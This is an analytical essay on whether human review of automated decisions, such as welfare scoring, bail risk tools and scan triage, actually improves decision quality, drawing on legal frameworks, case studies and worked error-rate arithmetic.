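# Human oversight of automated decisions: does it make the decisions better?

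## What oversight is and how decision quality is measured

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving a person the power and duty to check, change or stop an automated decision in a particular case. An automated decision is one that software makes alone, or recommends so strongly that the recommendation usually stands. Courts use such software to estimate whether defendants will turn up for trial, welfare agencies use it to select claims for investigation, hospitals use it to read scans, and employers use it to sort applicants. Laws often require a person to check the result. Whether the check makes the decisions better is a separate question, and answering it requires being clear about what the person does and what "better" means.

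Poland's job centres ran a system of this kind from 2014 to 2019. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and picked the answers from preset lists, and software added up the points. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a score based on 24 questions, with up to 8 points an answer and a maximum total of 155. People with more than 22 points and up to 59 went into a second group, which could apply for training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People with more than 59 went into a third group, which in practice got almost none of these, though its members kept free health insurance without having to look for work. The clerk could accept or refuse the result. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the system and its abolition, clerks overrode it in just under 1 case in 100. The main reason they did so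 this rarely was that they lacked the time to look closely, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

That low override rate alone is weak evidence that the clerks reviewed the software's decisions poorly. If the software had sorted 99 people in 100 correctly, clerks should have overridden it in about 1 case in 100. To judge the clerks, we would need to know which people the software put in the wrong group, and that requires a standard for deciding which group is right.

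### Forms of oversight

The Polish clerks had the final say, an arrangement in which software recommends and a named person decides. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. Between the two, a person watches a system act by itself and steps in when something looks wrong, as the safety driver of a self-driving car does. Some organisations bring in a person only after a complaint. In Poland's automated check of health insurance, according to the digital-rights publication GISWatch, a patient reported as uninsured signs a statement of disagreement and then has two weeks to produce evidence, usually pay slips.

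Engineers have short names for some forms of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who gives approval and "on the loop" for one who monitors. It reserves "in the loop" for cases that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

Governments disagree about whether a recommendation counts as an automated decision. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool proposes the next action in immigration cases. In a statement reproduced by the ICO, the data-protection regulator, the department says that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, because it only makes recommendations, which staff accept or reject. By contrast, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies its rules even where an officer makes the final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy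 regulator for the EU's own institutions, is closer to Canada's position. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) advises organisations to treat a system as if it operated alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The Polish numbers support the broader definition, because a recommendation that staff leave in place 99 times in 100 is hard to tell from a decision.

The overseer need not be the person who uses the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where software scores head scans for bleeding and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist then audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in how well the software performs over time. The paper classes correcting one patient's report as real-time oversight, retraining the software after months of monitoring as systemic oversight,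 and enforcing laws and contracts as compliance oversight. The last two overlap with institutional oversight, which checks whether and how an organisation may use a system, before and during use, rather than checking individual cases.

Two kinds of error can undermine a person's review of an automated decision. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite other available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgment. An override rate does not reveal either error, because it does not record why people accept or reject the output. For example, a Polish clerk who accepted a bad score out of fear of a supervisor may have seen that it was wrong.

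### Measures of decision quality

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the quality of the system's decisions, so "quality" needs a definition. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives its goal as "efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions". Accuracy is the obvious measure to start with, but it leaves out more than one might expect.

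A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is acting against someone who should have been left alone, and a false negative is failing to act when action was due. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to bail. A false positive there is a defendant who has to post cash bail but would have committed no crime if released without it. A false negative is a defendant who is released without cash bail and then commits a crime. A single error rate combines the two kinds of error. For example, SNAP, the US food-aid programme, had a payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. That measure includes both overpayments and underpayments (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*), so the same rate could come mostly from either one.

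When software flags people, the measure that matters most to them is its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions justified an algorithm for checking housing benefit with a pilot in which 2 of every 3 cases it rated high-risk involved a wrong payment. After three years of use, the share was 1 in 3, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The campaign group put the cost of the needless checks at about £4.4 million.

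A fall in positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, does not prove that the software got worse, because it also depends on how common the problem is. If 100 of 10,000 claims are wrong, software that catches 90 of them and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct claims will flag 585 claims (90 wrong and 495 correct), so only about 15% of its flags are right. It still classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but software that flagged nothing would classify 99% correctly.

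Consistency means that like cases get like decisions, whoever handles them. It was one of the main arguments for the Polish score, because critics of the earlier system complained that it left room for frontline staff's discretion and produced different policies in different places. Practice still varied under the score. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer made the final decision in many areas, while in others its result was just one part of a broader assessment. A rule can also be applied consistently and still be unfair. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that the Polish software added one point to every woman's total, so only a man could score zero.

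Equal treatment is hard to measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. The women's rate is three quarters of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness, but overseers often have discretion to decide whether it amounts to unfairness. With ten candidates of each sex, the gap is one person. An overseer who sees applications one at a time would not notice the gap, because it appears only in the totals.

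The last common measure is reversal on appeal. Appeals are easy to count and each includes a second review of the decision, but they undercount errors badly. Someone has to know that a decision was wrong, have a right to contest it, and think the effort worthwhile. Hardly anyone appeals an error in their own favour. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, 20 of the people harmed appeal and 15 of them win, this measure counts only 15 errors. Poland is the extreme case because the law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision or to demand that a person intervene, and the ministry kept the scoring rules secret. The undercount is also uneven. GISWatch reports that the health-insurance check relies on a national ID number that some migrants lack, and that homeless people often lack documents, so the people the system is most likely to fail may also find it hardest to prove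 an error.

### Person, machine, or both

A study of oversight can measure how well the person performs alone, how well the machine performs alone, and how well the two perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as the two together doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the two together doing better than either one alone.

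Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference between augmentation and synergy with two tasks from a single experiment. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software alone 73%, and people with the software's advice 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy. They suggest that people who are better than the software at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

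The right comparison depends on whether a person has to make the decision. If law or ethics requires one, an agency can use augmentation, the pair's gain over the person alone, to judge whether the software is worth buying. If the software could decide alone, the agency needs to compare the pair with the software. In the hotel task, the pair scored four percentage points lower than the software did alone. A study that only compares people with and without advice can find a large benefit from the advice without showing whether human oversight improves on the software's own decisions.

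*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that testing a tool by itself on benchmark data does not show how well people will decide when they use it. People also change as they keep using a tool, so the paper splits its full effect into an immediate effect, on someone who sees its advice for the first time, and a habituation effect, which is the change that comes with repeated use. Advice that helps in the first week could do harm by the tenth if users stop looking closely. A third quantity, the skilling effect, compares a person who has lost the tool after using it with one who never had it. If long use erodes skill, the baseline of how well a person decides alone also changes over time. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with any of these issues.

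### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these measures depend on someone eventually learning the right answer, and often nobody does. For example, a judge finds out whether a defendant would return to court only if the defendant is released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive well beyond criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out. It also affects the Polish case, since nobody can observe what training would have done for a person who was refused it.

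The problem distorts both the software and its evaluation. Following the reasoning in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on released defendants estimates risk only among people a judge already thought safe enough to release, which is narrower than what the court needs to know. For detained defendants, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that one can compare the machine's prediction only with the human decision, not with the truth. That comparison counts every disagreement with the judge as the machine's mistake.

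Researchers can partly get around this problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews bail studies that rely on some courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release some defendants of a kind that strict judges detain, and the outcomes of those releases indicate how similar detained defendants would have behaved. Researchers have no such outcomes for defendants whom every judge would detain. They can estimate them, but every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

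Ben-Michael and colleagues studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw the software's recommendation in a random selection of cases. Their design can measure how much the recommendations change the judge's error rate, even though the error rate itself is unknown. A false positive is a defendant who was given cash bail but would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe these defendants directly, but their number equals all the defendants who would behave well without cash bail, minus those the judge released without it who did behave well. The first number is unknown, but random selection makes its share about the same with and without recommendations, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it and leaves only observable quantities. For the software alone, the design gives only a range, because a judge decided every case.

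### When a reviewer helps

Suppose now that the right answers are known. A machine makes yes-or-no decisions and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer reverses a share *c* of its errors and a share *w* of its correct answers. With only two possible answers, reversing an error always puts it right and reversing a correct answer always spoils it. After review the share of correct decisions is

*a*(1 − *w*) + *c*(1 − *a*) = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*

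so review improves accuracy only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *wa*. Put another way, more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be right.

Take 1,000 cases of which the machine gets 900 right. A reviewer who catches 40 of the 100 errors and reverses just 5% of the correct answers sounds careful. But 5% of 900 is 45, and the final count is 895. The bar also rises as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. The same reviewer, with the same two rates, does this:

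| Machine correct, of 1,000 | Errors put right | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

Automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *w*, so a warning against one can easily make the other worse. The Polish clerks overrode the system in under 1% of cases, so even if every override was right, their review raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

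Some models of review leave *w* out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the simplifying assumption that reviewers always give the correct answer, to keep the effects of other variables clear. Under this assumption, review can never do harm, so the only remaining question is how much of it to use.

The calculation should include the cost of review, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition that does. If an error costs *L* and a review costs *k*, then in the notation above review is worth its cost only when *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa* exceeds *k*/*L*. With a £5 review and a £500 error, the reviewer has to improve the result by more than one case in 100. Since the machine's confidence varies from case to case, it may be worth reviewing only some of them. Suppose 800 of the 1,000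 cases are clear and the machine gets 780 of them right, while the other 200 are doubtful and it gets 120 right. The reviewer from the example lowers the total by reviewing the clear cases. If they review only the doubtful ones, they fix 32 errors and spoil 6 correct answers, which raises the total from 900 to 926.

So far every error has counted the same, but in the head-scan example a missed bleed is worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is 20 times as bad, and that the machine's 100 errors are 50 missed bleeds and 50 false alarms. Two reviewers each fix 30 missed bleeds and 10 false alarms, and each change 45 correct answers to wrong ones. Reviewer A adds 45 false alarms. Reviewer B adds 15 false alarms and dismisses 30 real bleeds that the machine had flagged.

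| | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Correct, of 1,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Reviewer A | 20 | 85 | 895 | 485 |
| Reviewer B | 50 | 55 | 895 | 1,055 |

The two reviewers are equally accurate, and both are slightly less accurate than no review. But when errors are weighted by harm, A cuts the total by more than half, while B doesn't reduce it. A's review is worth having once a missed bleed is counted as about 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio can't be found by counting errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* leaves such quantities to estimation or to a documented policy process. In a bail court, that would mean deciding how much weight to give a needless night in jail and how much to give a crime by someone the judge released.

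## The case for an accountable person with the final say

Many legislators, data-protection authorities and administrative lawyers believe that a person who has to answer for a decision should have the final say on it. One argument for this is that the person will improve decisions by catching errors the software can't. The other arguments would hold even if the person caught no errors.

### How a person is supposed to catch errors

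*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a student who keeps doing badly in exams and assignments. A system that applies fixed standards would penalise the student. A teacher who talks to the student might learn that they have an undiagnosed illness or look after siblings at home, and could then extend a deadline or arrange tutoring.

Spelled out, the argument behind this example runs as follows:

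1. Software applies rules to recorded data. Someone may have written the rules, or a machine-learning system may have found them as patterns in past cases.
2. The record leaves out some facts that matter to the decision.
3. A person can learn those facts and recognise that the case is an exception.
4. A person who has to give reasons, and who may suffer for a bad decision, will take the trouble to look.
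5. So the person catches errors that the software would have let through.

The argument doesn't require people to be better than software at weighing evidence. The teacher could be worse at predicting grades from past marks and still improve the decision, because the teacher has information the software lacks. Better software using the same data would not remove that advantage. A school could record more facts about its students, but someone has to design the form in advance, and some students' circumstances won't fit it.

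Administrative lawyers also care about who holds the power to decide. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* starts from the rule that whoever is given a power must exercise it themselves, unless the law allows delegation. A court might find unlawful delegation if a computer appears to have taken the decision. This fits the argument about exceptions, since officials are given discretion partly so they can treat unusual cases differently.

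Reviewers who catch errors don't always improve decisions overall, because they also overturn correct answers. Defenders of giving a person the final say can argue that requiring reviewers to justify overrides would keep bad ones rare, because reviewers would override only when they had found a specific reason. But if only overrides need a justification, agreeing with the software becomes the safest choice for reviewers, and they may stop looking for errors.

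### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Corrêa and colleagues distinguish three purposes of oversight: reducing error and bias, having someone to answer for the result, and bringing empathy into the decision. Only the first is purely about decision quality.

Dignity is a separate reason for giving a person the final say. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, lists it among the rights that automated decisions can threaten, and warns that such systems may treat people as mere data points. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably object that nobody considered their case, even if the decision was correct. The right to be heard is similar, because people can want to put their side to someone who can respond, whatever the outcome.

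The need for someone to answer for the result is only partly about the quality of decisions. Software has no legal personality, so victims can't get compensation from it and penalties can't deter it. Compensation matters however accurate the decisions are. Deterrence is supposed to improve decisions by making people more careful, but that prediction could be false.

These reasons can justify review that makes decisions slightly worse. The careful reviewer in the earlier example lowered the number of correct decisions from 900 to 895 in 1,000. Anyone who thinks a hearing for everyone is worth five more errors should say so, because five more people would get a wrong decision. It's less clear that these reasons require a person to have the final say in every case. An agency could hear people after an automated decision and pay the compensation. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats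 when a system fails, which would give the public someone to blame without fixing the cause.

### What data-protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Levitina explains that the article is worded as an individual right but operates as a general prohibition. The exceptions are decisions that are needed for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. Even in these cases, people generally keep the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision.

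The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Taken literally, that word would let a clerk take a decision outside the article with one click. The data-protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines from 2017. According to Levitina, the guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers information beyond the software's output. If a person merely applies the output, the decision is still solely automated. Some of the Polish job-centre clerks would have failed this test, since the EDPS reports that certain local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

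The guidelines cover what the reviewer can do and what they look at. Levitina criticises the GDPR for setting no requirements for the quality of the human's part in the decision. She also describes an incentive for organisations to add a reviewer so that they can claim the decision falls outside Article 22 and not tell people that software was involved. Those people would have little chance of finding out whether the review was real.

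The article may change. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among member states in March 2026 appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, ahead of talks with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

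The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the general prohibition in Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now let software alone take most significant decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In return, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

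These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define that phrase fully. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision came from profiling (the automated analysis of personal data to make predictions about someone). Ministers can also make regulations that settle particular kinds of case. If an official's involvement is meaningful, the person affected has no rights under Article 22C, however much the software influenced the official. Home Office staff accept or reject the IPIC tool's recommendations, so whether the safeguards apply when they accept one depends on whether accepting it counts as meaningful involvement.

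The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if someone had that opportunity, even if they never used it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and welfare. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must supply a system that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers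 can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it. This requirement assumes that awareness helps, which is an empirical claim. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty would be hard to enforce. An on-screen warning about the bias does little for a clerk who has no time to check the file.

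Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Its duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer delayed them. The new dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems on the market before the 2027 date will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

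### The duty to inquire before signing

Article 22C does not apply when a British official is meaningfully involved in a decision, but the official's decision must still be lawful. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older duty then requires the official to ask questions about the software.

The duty comes from a dispute in the 1970s over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the plan was unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive schools. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the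 teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that when a machine's recommendation materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is needed would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. For example, the British housing-benefit algorithm's high-risk ratings were right only one time in three. An official who treated such a rating as strong evidence of a wrong payment, without asking how often the ratings were right, would have missed something important even after reading the whole file.

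Courts apply the Tameside duty leniently. Huq cites a 2014 judgment in which the court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, not merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wants a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability may become essential to a rational decision.

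If courts accept this argument, an official with the final say would have to do more than sign the decision. But an official can make adequate inquiries and still decide wrongly, so the duty doesn't guarantee better decisions. Most caseworkers also can't measure a system's error rate themselves, so their employer would have to test the system and give them the results.

### What the EDPS warns against

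The 2025 EDPS report sets a higher standard than these laws do, although it is explicitly not a legal interpretation. It counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the decisions. Under the GDPR guidelines, the involvement of a reviewer who had full authority and studied every file would count as meaningful even if it made the results worse. The EDPS definition avoids that problem, but it makes "meaningful oversight improves decisions" true by definition. Researchers still need to find out how often real reviewers provide such oversight.

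Much of the report is a list of assumptions that the EDPS considers too optimistic. Several concern the software, such as the assumption that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Software often fails to detect them. In the student example, nothing in the marks would show that this student needs a conversation, so the teacher would have to look into the case without being prompted. Other assumptions are that the machine's output doesn't influence reviewers' judgment, and that reviewers know what to do and have the authority and tools to do it. The EDPS also rejects the idea that human review can make up for a defective system.

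Explanations from the software may not help either. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. This weakens the argument that requiring people to give reasons makes them examine the case, because they can just repeat the software's reason.

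It also matters whom the person answers to. The EDPS cites a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that wasn't. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employee who answers mainly to a manager may look more carefully for errors that cost the company money than for errors that harm applicants.

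### What would refute the argument

The step saying that software applies rules to recorded data mostly describes how current systems work. It would matter less if software could itself interview applicants about their circumstances. The argument's other steps are empirical, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The record leaves out facts that matter | People who also interview the applicant decide no better than people who see only the file |
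| A person can learn these facts and recognise an exception | Reviewers with enough time and information still miss exceptions that researchers planted |
| Having to give reasons makes people look | Reviewers randomly assigned to justify their decisions catch no more errors than other reviewers |
| Review makes decisions better | Half or more of the overrides are wrong, when all errors count equally |

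A refutation in one setting would not settle the matter in others. For example, interviews might reveal a lot about a family's need for housing but very little about whether a card payment is fraudulent. No result in the table would refute the arguments from dignity or the right to be heard, though it could show how many extra errors result from acting on them.

Defenders of human review can explain away almost any bad result by saying that the reviewers lacked time or power. To test the claim that review improves decisions, we have to set the conditions for it beforehand. The EDPS takes four from earlier research: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. If reviewers who meet all four still don't improve the decisions, the claim is wrong for that kind of case. If review works under these conditions but few agencies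 provide them, the claim is right but gives little support to laws that require a reviewer without requiring the conditions.

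## The case for letting the more accurate predictor decide

Opponents of giving a person the final say also base their case on accuracy. When a person and a machine give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the machine is more accurate overall, it must be right in more than half of these disagreements. A person who always replaced the machine's answer with their own would therefore make the decisions worse. Giving a person the final say can improve decisions only if they can tell in which disagreements they are right, and opponents think people are bad at that.

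### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, someone thinks over the evidence, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the evidence, so the same facts always give the same answer. Those facts can be of any kind, including a psychiatrist's impression of a patient.

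Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did at least as well in every one, after a later correction changed the only result favouring the clinicians to a tie. The oldest study dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but they were much worse at predicting who would fail and left many cases undecided.

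A 1943 study by Sarbin casts doubt on the idea that people predict better because they can talk to the person concerned. College counsellors predicted students' grades, and so did a formula that used only an aptitude score and the student's school grades. The counsellors had both of those, plus more tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the formula did, and men's grades less accurately.

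Grove and Meehl also summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was fairly large, such as 60% correct against 50%. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. The clinicians never had less information than the formula, and in most studies they had more. The 8 studies that favoured clinicians had no field or profession in common, and clinicians' experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% and found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews.

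In nearly half of these studies, the person and the formula were about equally accurate, so in those settings the case for the formula depends on cost. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient at a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The studies also compare a person working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't show how well a person does after seeing the formula's answer. Clinicians often said that they used both methods. Grove and Meehl replied that if an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to choose which prediction to follow.

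### Why people lose to a formula

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, separates what a judge knows into three parts. The first is the recorded facts, which the software also has. The second is useful facts that nobody recorded, such as a gang tattoo. The third is noise, which includes the judge's tiredness and details of the defendant's manner that reveal little. Seeing the defendant in person gives a judge more of both the useful facts and the noise, which may be hard to tell apart. For example, a defendant who seems remorseful may just be good at looking sorry.

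Noise does harm even when a judge's usual way of weighing the facts is sound. Suppose a judge's risk rating is *S* + *e*, where *S* is the rating they would give the same file on average and *e* is that day's departure from it. If *e* has nothing to do with the outcome, and *S* has a correlation of *r* with it, the correlation between the judge's actual rating and the outcome is

*r* × √(var *S* / (var *S* + var *e*))

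If a judge's average habits correlate at 0.5 with the outcome, and random error adds a third as much variance as those habits produce, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcome falls to about 0.43. A formula that copied the habits without the error would keep the full 0.5, so it would predict more accurately than the judge.

Consistently giving weight to something irrelevant is a different fault. If a judge always distrusts nervous defendants, that habit is part of *S*, and a formula that copied the judge would copy it. To remove the habit, someone has to fit the formula to what defendants later did, which shows whether nervousness predicts anything.

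### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception to his argument. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data used to build it.

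Defenders of statistical prediction accept this point, which is the same as the earlier one about a teacher who discovers that a student is ill, but they dispute how often such cases occur. The broken leg is a special case because the fact is certain and its effect on the evening is nearly certain. Most reasons for an override are weaker. For example, a caseworker who finds an applicant evasive could be wrong about the evasiveness or about what it implies.

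Suppose the formula predicts that 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 of them do. Five of the 100 who stay at home have broken legs. A reviewer correctly overrides the formula for all five, but also overrides it for 40 people who only seem unusual. If those 40 are as likely to go as the rest, 36 of them will go. The reviewer has corrected 9 predictions and made 36 wrong, so the number of correct predictions falls from 900 to 873. Finding five real exceptions makes up for only about six groundless overrides.

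In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. This could happen because almost every file contains something unusual, and a reviewer who refuses someone a loan or parole never learns whether the exception was real. But how often it happens will vary with the kind of decision. Serious gaps in the file may be common among people claiming disability benefits, for example, even if broken legs are rare among cinema-goers.

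### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested the argument in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using judges' decisions to jail or release defendants before trial. Their data covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City from late 2008 to late 2013 and faced this decision. The judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so the researchers trained their model to predict that risk. The paper's main figures for "crime" therefore count missed court dates.

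The model used the defendant's current charge, record and age, but not race. It was built with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants by using the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. The invented numbers below show how they compared the model with the judges. Each row starts with 100 similar defendants.

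| | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 10 | 90 | 15 |
| Strict judges | 20 | 80 | 13 |
| Lenient judges, then the model jails 10 more | 20 | 80 | 9 |

The strict judges jail ten more people than the lenient ones and prevent two missed court dates by doing so. The model starts with the 90 people the lenient judges released and picks the ten it rates riskiest. The researchers know which of the 90 missed court, so they can count how many missed court dates the model would have prevented. In the real data, the model's choices would have prevented more than the strict judges' choices did. The strict judges had picked their extra detainees from across the range of predicted risk, rather than mainly from the top.

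Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated using the model to decide whom to release throughout the city. With the same number of people in jail, crime fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Judges might have had other goals, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. The researchers also built a second model to predict what the judges would decide, and following its predictions led to better results than the judges' actual decisions. This is what we would expect if much of the variation in the judges' decisions was noise.

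The two simulated gains are less certain than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. That comparison only adds people to jail, so it doesn't depend on outcomes nobody observed. The citywide simulation also releases people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to assume that these people would behave much like released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed some of them because of something alarming that wasn't in the file, the model would do worse in practice. The 41.9% figure depends heavily on this assumption, because it comes from releasing many more people. The simulation also gives the model complete control, whereas real judges can ignore a score. It holds everything else fixed, although police and prosecutors might charge people differently once they know which information the model uses.

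Later work on New York supports a weaker claim about the judges. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) write that predicting missed court dates is intrinsically hard even for experienced judges, because people reason poorly about probabilities. In a separate paper, Rambachan tested whether judges' choices could reflect accurate predictions combined with different priorities or private information. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher, but many judges may still predict reasonably well.

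### Whether the machine really is better

The argument applies only where the machine predicts better than the person it would replace, and Kleinberg's model does not establish this for the tools courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most of these tools rely on older and simpler statistics. They cite a review of six pretrial tools that measured how often each would rate a random defendant who went on to fail as riskier than a random one who didn't. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, where a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe comparisons between people and algorithms as having mixed results.

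The gap in accuracy between people and algorithms is sometimes tiny. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, members of the public who learned after each case whether they had been right predicted reoffending with 64% accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, scored 65%, and the researchers' own simple model scored 68%. The algorithms had a larger advantage on other data, especially when participants got no feedback, which is closer to a judge's situation because judges rarely find out promptly how a case turned out.

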